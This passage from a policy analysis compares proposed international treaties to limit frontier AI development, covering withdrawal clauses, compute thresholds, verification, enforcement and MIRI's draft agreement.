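The easier an inducement is to withdraw, the safer it is for the treaty and the less the receiving country can rely on it. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, including those in countries that had done nothing wrong. Governments that gave up their own ambitions in return for access would want the treaty to forbid such cut-offs unless the treaty body had found a breach. They might also ask for equal control over any computing fund, as developing countries have over the ozone fund.

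None of this would do much to attract the United States or China, which have their own models and experts. Each would join mainly because it was confident that the other was also bound, and that confidence would depend partly on how easily the other could leave.

### Withdrawal and expiry

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must describe those events in a notice to the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance, but no other state has to approve its reasons.

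North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, during its dispute with inspectors, that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it owed only one more day of notice. Many governments did not accept this, and the parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

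The notice period was meant to give other states time to respond, but they had to agree on how, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment. An AI treaty could apply a similar rule to chips, but the rule would be harder to apply to models because nobody could be sure that a state had returned every copy.

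Treaties can also expire. New START took effect in February 2011 for a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia extended it by the full five years in 2021. When it expired in February 2026, they could not extend it again and had no successor ready. A fixed term can make it easier for a government to join, but the treaty may expire when relations are too poor to negotiate another, as they were after Russia invaded Ukraine.

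### When should limits on AI end?

Many supporters of a limit on AI development want it to last only until developers can build more powerful systems safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how the parties to a treaty could decide when that time has come. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to a cap on training compute, that some less capable countries have not joined, and that no party can switch off another's chips.

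Finke surveyed nine earlier treaties and found that none specified an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly covered how a dissatisfied state could leave.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in dispute |
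| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | One year, after an initial four years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year, longer for a state at war | Nobody |

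Finke's appendix gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X requires three.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it reflects the real danger even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the limit in place permanently. It should be verifiable, so that all parties can tell when it has been met. It should leave states enough control over their own decisions and, preferably, have worked in an earlier treaty.

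Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order depends on the assumption that governments see AI as a risk comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, which the American government's position in 2026 does not support. A less worried government would probably put sovereignty first.

A fixed end date is easy to verify but may arrive before the danger has passed. Developers could also prepare large training runs to start when the limit lapses. A period without serious AI incidents would be weak evidence that lifting the limit is safe, because it would show only that models were safe while the limit applied. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. One database that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

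The only condition Finke rates high for accuracy is progress in preparing for advanced AI, including safety research, but such progress is hard to define. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. If the parties to a treaty had accepted the first result as proof of safety, they would have relaxed the limit too early.

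Finke therefore recommends setting the limit first and agreeing later on the conditions for relaxing it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

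This differs from the 1985 ozone convention, which postponed the restrictions themselves. It also gives the new organisation time to see how a limit affects safety research. But a fixed compute limit would become less strict over five years as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, the same compute would achieve 243 times as much by the end; if they became six times as efficient each year, it would achieve almost 7,800 times as much. Finke accepts that AI would continue to improve under the limit. On these figures, however, the parties would need to keep lowering the limit while the organisation worked out when it could safely rise.

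The five-year deadline also favours any party that wants no limit, because it can refuse both the conditions and the extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could likewise continue for two more years by default while talks went on, although a government might not sign without a firm end date.

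### Is four months' notice enough?

During the agreement, Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre. The parties need to be free to respond before it catches up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months.

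A short notice period makes joining less risky, because a government knows it can leave quickly if the treaty begins to endanger it. This may be especially useful to an American president asking the Senate to consent. A short notice period also makes a violation less likely, since a government that wants to leave may be willing to wait four months but not two years. Finke notes that four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

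Drafters can use the time it takes to build a data centre to estimate how quickly an outsider could catch up, but not to decide how much warning the parties need when one of them leaves. The United States and China already have large data centres. Under a training limit, these could run finished models for customers, and either state could switch its own to training on the day its withdrawal notice expired.

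Suppose the United States gave notice of withdrawal and China gave its own 30 days later. The United States would be free of the treaty's limits on training for a month while China was still bound, which is long enough for about ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The treaty could remove this advantage by letting any other party leave on the same date as the first. The Washington Naval Treaty went further, since Japan's notice in December 1934 ended it for all parties two years later.

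Even with a common exit date, a short notice period would probably worry China more than the United States. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, China would start from behind whichever country left, and if the United States left, China would have only four months to prepare.

The parties could also respond to Finke's outsider without withdrawing. If a country outside the treaty began building a large data centre, they could vote to raise their common limit within weeks, and the treaty would survive. They could then require 12 months' notice from a state that wanted to leave by itself. Finke acknowledges that monitoring chips outside the treaty would weaken the case for four months' notice, since the parties would learn of a new rival earlier. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would include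 no withdrawal clause.

Longer notice reassures the other parties only if they can still see what the departing state is doing. North Korea expelled international inspectors before it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. An AI treaty should therefore keep inspectors and monitoring devices in place until the notice period ends, and treat removing them earlier as a breach that allows the other parties to suspend their own limits immediately.

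## Testing published AI treaty proposals

Finke's proposed agreement would let a state leave on four months' notice. A draft treaty from the nonprofit MIRI requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The notice periods differ because the proposals have different aims. Finke plans for governments to agree within five years on when to relax the limit. MIRI's researchers think it could take decades before developers can build superintelligence safely, and they want to prevent it until then.

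Researchers and campaigners wrote all the proposals below, and no government is known to have adopted one as a basis for negotiation. They are still worth comparing because each has to settle the same questions: what form the agreement takes, which terms it fixes, who can change its numerical limits and how quickly, how compliance is checked, what happens after a breach, which states must join and how a state can leave.

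### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out 15 articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in human extinction, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt. They accept that the halt would mean losing useful AI and the United States' lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets.

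The draft sets four rules for training:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a new model, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must report the run in advance and show its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
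- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval is necessary.
- **Existing models:** developers may add up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these had been published and could not be recalled. A country whose companies finished a large model before the treaty took effect would keep it. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date, the rule rewards whoever is ahead when it takes effect, and it would give developers a reason to rush their largest training runs while diplomats negotiated.

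Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each party must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. It must also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, and update it every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

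The most controversial article restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that a compute limit cannot last without such restrictions. They point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, on top of the usual yearly gains in efficiency. If such gains continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

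To check the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop a different approach to AI without being noticed. The ban would also face legal challenges. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

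### A council of two governments

An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, controls the treaty. The Council acts by consensus, adopts the budget and appoints the director-general who runs the technical body. Either government can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other states can join the treaty, but they get a seat on the Council only if both members agree.

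Inspectors would watch declared data centres continuously. If they cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off, so operators gain nothing by making a data centre hard to inspect. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, may get lighter physical checks, which makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves an obvious place to cheat.

The MIRI draft's rules for undeclared sites are much weaker. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either government can block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Council votes to stop it. Once the MIRI draft's Council approves an inspection, the state has 24 hours to grant access, but the inspectors also need the state's approval.

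The two governments would therefore depend heavily on their own intelligence services. The draft obliges the technical body to give them everything it learns, unfiltered, and forbids parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. Parties must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A programmer in a secret Chinese or American project could then report it abroad, but might find it harder to leave the country than to make the report.

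These terms would be uncomfortable for countries other than the United States and China. A French company such as Mistral would need written permission from American and Chinese officials to do a 10²³ FLOP training run in France, and both governments would receive the information it submitted. France would have no vote on the rules.

### What happens after a tenfold gain in efficiency

Suppose researchers discover a method that cuts the compute needed for any capability tenfold. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the treaty allows, can now produce a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP. The director-general decides that delay would be a security risk, and on the same day lowers that limit to 10²³ FLOP and the monitoring threshold to 10²¹. None of the treaties on ships, ozone or chemical weapons gives a single official this power.

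The new numbers last for 30 days and then lapse unless the Council approves them. If American companies expect to gain more from the discovery than Chinese ones, the United States can withhold its consent and the old numbers will return. It might not have to wait 30 days, because the draft does not make clear whether the general veto over the technical body's decisions applies to emergency changes. The draft also leaves open whether the director-general may reissue the same change on day 31.

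The lapse would matter less for large runs, because China's inspectors could still refuse approval for each American run above 10²² FLOP, and China could veto adding the new method to the approved list. The gap is below 10²² FLOP, where developers need no approval and the list does not apply. With the new method, a run just under that threshold would match one that used to take 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the original ban's threshold of 10²⁴. After a second tenfold gain, such a run would match one at the original ban's threshold, and nobody would have to report it.

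Small clusters create a similar problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming a fast, low-precision number format and half the chips' rated speed. After the discovery, the same chips could produce an equivalent model in about 73 days. To bring that back up to two years, the director-general would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 chips to one or two. The draft allows this, but inspectors could hardly find all the clusters newly over the limit within 30 days.

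A drafter could fix the lapse by reversing the default, as the snapback clause did for Iran. An emergency reduction would then stay in force until both governments agreed to end it. This would make the director-general far more powerful, and the two governments would probably fight harder over the appointment.

### "Protective Actions"

A party that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, and the other party must give one within five days. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of rated speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so only the inspectors and devices already on site could catch it in time. The Council then decides whether there was a violation, and can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft does not make an accused member abstain, so a finding against the United States or China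 would need that government's consent.

Under Article XII, a party may also take "Protective Actions" without asking the Council first, provided it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. The party should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in an emergency. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, it must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to treat a justified action as aggression.

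Under the draft's presumption about unauthorised runs, a secret run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could trigger Article XII, even though DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, took about that much compute to train. The proportionality requirement might rule out an air strike in such a case, but the attacking government would judge that first, and the Council would review the decision only later. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also block a finding against itself.

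Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would use force regardless of a treaty's terms, and that clear rules would deter violations and discourage misuse. This is a fair point about states that have accepted the rules, but a state outside the treaty has not, and the UN Charter still protects it. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run is an attack or a sign of an imminent one.

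One of the draft's precedents also counts against it. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but inspectors have since been unable to account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could have a worse result, because it would destroy the chips but not necessarily every copy of the model. The register of chips would also serve as a list of targets, which military planners would consider before agreeing to submit one.

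### Amending, joining and leaving MIRI's agreement

The Council can amend even the main text, and an amendment takes effect for every party once the Council's two members agree. This avoids the years of ratification that delayed the aviation amendment, but it could bind a hundred other governments to articles they had never accepted. The US Senate would probably object as well, since a president's representative could rewrite a treaty that the Senate had approved. A review conference every three years would let other parties comment and recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore.

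The agreement needs both the United States and China to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties. But the draft has no article on its entry into force, even though several of its deadlines run from the date it enters into force.

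Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is hard to bring into a treaty because China does not accept it as a state. The draft copies Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

A state that leaves must give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment, or destroy them under supervision, before its year of notice ends. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. This largely removes the advantage of leaving, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate in disarming itself. A government might also refuse to join a treaty that it could leave only by giving up an industry.

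MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. Its *Summary* of the draft describes a gradual path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test verification methods together. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step, but advance warning of training runs would be a much larger concession.

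Of these proposals, the MIRI draft is the most complete attempt to block ways around a compute limit. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of the danger could reasonably find the alternatives too weak. The main objection is that the draft restrains the two leading states only while both want restraint. Once they disagree, the Council cannot inspect or punish either, and the remaining options are to leave the treaty or attack a nuclear power.

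The draft is also becoming outdated. It mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues say a treaty would also have to control the use of finished models if they could do much of the work of AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability, but models have improved a great deal since then.

### The version with a council of fifteen

An earlier version of the draft, on the website of the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits but very different institutions. This version would create an international agency with a conference of all parties, in which each party has one vote. The conference would meet at least once a year and could revise the annexes on the recommendation of a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council and the conference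 would elect the other ten members, but nobody would have a veto.

The response to the tenfold discovery would be different here. The director-general could again lower the limits for 30 days. The council would then have 24 hours to reach consensus and, if it failed, would decide by a majority of those present and voting. With all 15 members voting, eight could keep the lower limits in force even if the United States and China both objected. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough at a poorly attended meeting.

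A majority could also approve a challenge inspection in either country. But developers would need less permission for medium-sized runs, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would report such a run to the agency and could go ahead if the agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days. The agency would keep the details confidential unless it found a violation, so Mistral would not have to disclose them to two foreign governments.

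Amending the articles would be close to impossible, because every party would have to accept the change. An amendment recommended by the council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days, so every party would still have a veto. The rules on Protective Actions and withdrawal are essentially the same as in the MIRI draft.

This version is fairer to smaller states and would work better in an emergency. Its weakness is that the United States and China would have to let other countries set binding limits on their most valuable industry, so the two most important members may never join the council of fifteen. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that governments might not trust an international body with so much authority, and mentions starting with the two leading states as an alternative. The MIRI draft of November 2025 took that option, but its Council of two can deadlock.

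### Development on condition of an audit

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let companies keep developing more powerful models as long as each one passes its audits. The proposal is a list of provisions, not a full legal text. The treaty would apply to civilian and military models above a compute threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes would set the threshold and decide how to measure compute.

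A model above the threshold would go through three kinds of audit. Government specialists with access to its internal workings would test it at intervals during development, which might reveal dangers before release. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security against theft and its risk management. If the institutes were not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the parties would have to make sure development stopped. Cloud companies would also have to identify large customers and report how much computing those customers used.

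Much of this already exists in some form. British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and other dangerous industries routinely undergo security audits. Governments could start with testing and audits before agreeing on a permanent limit. A company with a safe model would lose some time but could keep the model, which should make the treaty easier to accept than MIRI's ban.

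A pause depends on tests that are not yet reliable enough for that purpose. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which cannot answer hard biology questions is probably unable to help make a biological weapon, but that a model which can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take time, and the treaty would have to specify whether the developer could continue training in the meantime.

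Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, would require developers to prove that their models are safe. The conditional treaty takes a similar approach, since the institutes must be convinced that a model is safe enough. If they applied this strictly, however, they might have to stop every frontier model, because nobody can currently prove that one is safe. The treaty could therefore ban frontier models or barely restrict them, depending on how much doubt the institutes tolerated.

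The institutes could lower the threshold without a new ratification after a tenfold gain in efficiency, but the proposal has no voting rule or deadline for this. The American institute might want to keep the old threshold while the British one wanted to lower it. The same problem would affect pauses. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so each government would have to trust the others' results. The American institute would judge American models, and the American government would have to order any pause. An institute that reported to the White House would find it hard to stop a leading American company, particularly if it suspected China's testers were being lenient.

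The proposal also has no rule on withdrawal and no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, and they insist that the parties include the United States and China. They expect that public and political support may come only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want governments to set up incident reporting early. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 partly supports this expectation, since it led to declarations within months but no treaty negotiations.

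Unlike several other proposals, the conditional treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would let only a joint laboratory train models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would ban anything larger. A joint laboratory could continue safety research on powerful models and might attract skilled staff. But it would also be a single place from which a dangerous model could leak, and the member states would compete for control of the laboratory.

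### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an international AI organisation that would assess governments, much as ICAO's auditors do in aviation. It would write standards for national regulation and certify the countries that met them. Certified countries would then have to restrict AI trade with the rest. Trager and colleagues suggest that firms should need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud companies could refuse to serve firms without one.

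Updating the licensing threshold may not require a treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the certifying body could be part of the UN or independent, and even non-governmental. One model is the International Organization for Standardization, whose technical standards shape national laws although states never ratify them. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the certifying body could publish a lower threshold and a date by which countries should adopt it. How soon the change took effect would then depend on national parliaments and regulators, unless national laws automatically followed the international threshold.

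A country that committed a breach would lose its certificate and much of its trade in AI. This gives the plan better enforcement than the conditional treaty, without using Protective Actions. A country could also leave by giving up its certificate, and would know in advance what it would lose.

The trade threat is weakest against the United States, because its allies would probably find a reason to restore its certificate. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the certifiers by moving a prohibited project into its defence ministry, even though the resulting model might be just as dangerous.

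### AI agents that follow a treaty

Legal scholars, including Matthijs Maas, have suggested building AI agents that obey treaties. These agents would follow their users' instructions but refuse any action that would break a specified agreement. For example, if a treaty banned unauthorised intrusion into foreign computers, an agent in a hacking test would stop when it reached a real company's network, even if continuing would improve its score.

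A treaty-following agent would apply the rule as it acts, without waiting for a government to enforce it, and millions of copies could do so at very little cost. If the United States and China could each confirm that the other's agents followed the rule, they might safely allow more uses of AI.

That confirmation is the hard part, because developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow its instructions in unfamiliar situations, and a foreign inspector would have to know that the model in use was the one that had passed the test. Someone would also have to decide what vague clauses meant, because two countries could train their agents on opposite readings of the same article. The idea might help governments carry out a treaty they had already agreed, but it does not settle who may train a model or what happens to a state that removes the constraint.

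### The proposals side by side

The table leaves out treaty-following agents, which would work inside a treaty and do not replace one.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Scholefield and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Full draft treaty led by two states | Full draft treaty with a new agency | Outline of a treaty that relies on national institutes | Certification of countries, possibly without a treaty |
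| **What it fixes** | Ban on superintelligence, and limits on training, chips and research | Nearly the same | Duty to audit models above a threshold, with no number | Standards for national regulation, with licences suggested above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| **Who changes the numbers** | Director-general at once for 30 days, then the United States and China together | Director-general at once for 30 days, then a majority of the council | The safety institutes, with no voting rule or deadline | The certifying body, after which countries change their own rules |
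| **How anyone checks** | Continuous monitoring, national intelligence, and challenge inspections if both powers agree | Continuous monitoring, and challenge inspections by majority vote | Public and private audits, reports from cloud companies, and inspections | The certifying body monitors each country |
| **After a breach** | Penalties by consensus, or action by any party, with force as a last resort | Penalties by majority, with the same right to act alone | The government must pause the model, with no penalty if it refuses | Loss of the certificate and of trade with certified countries |
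| **Who must join** | The United States and China | Open to all, with council seats for the five permanent Security Council members | The United States and China must be among the parties | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly |
| **How a state leaves** | 12 months' notice, after giving up large clusters and chip-making equipment | The same | No rule | It gives up its certificate and loses the trade |
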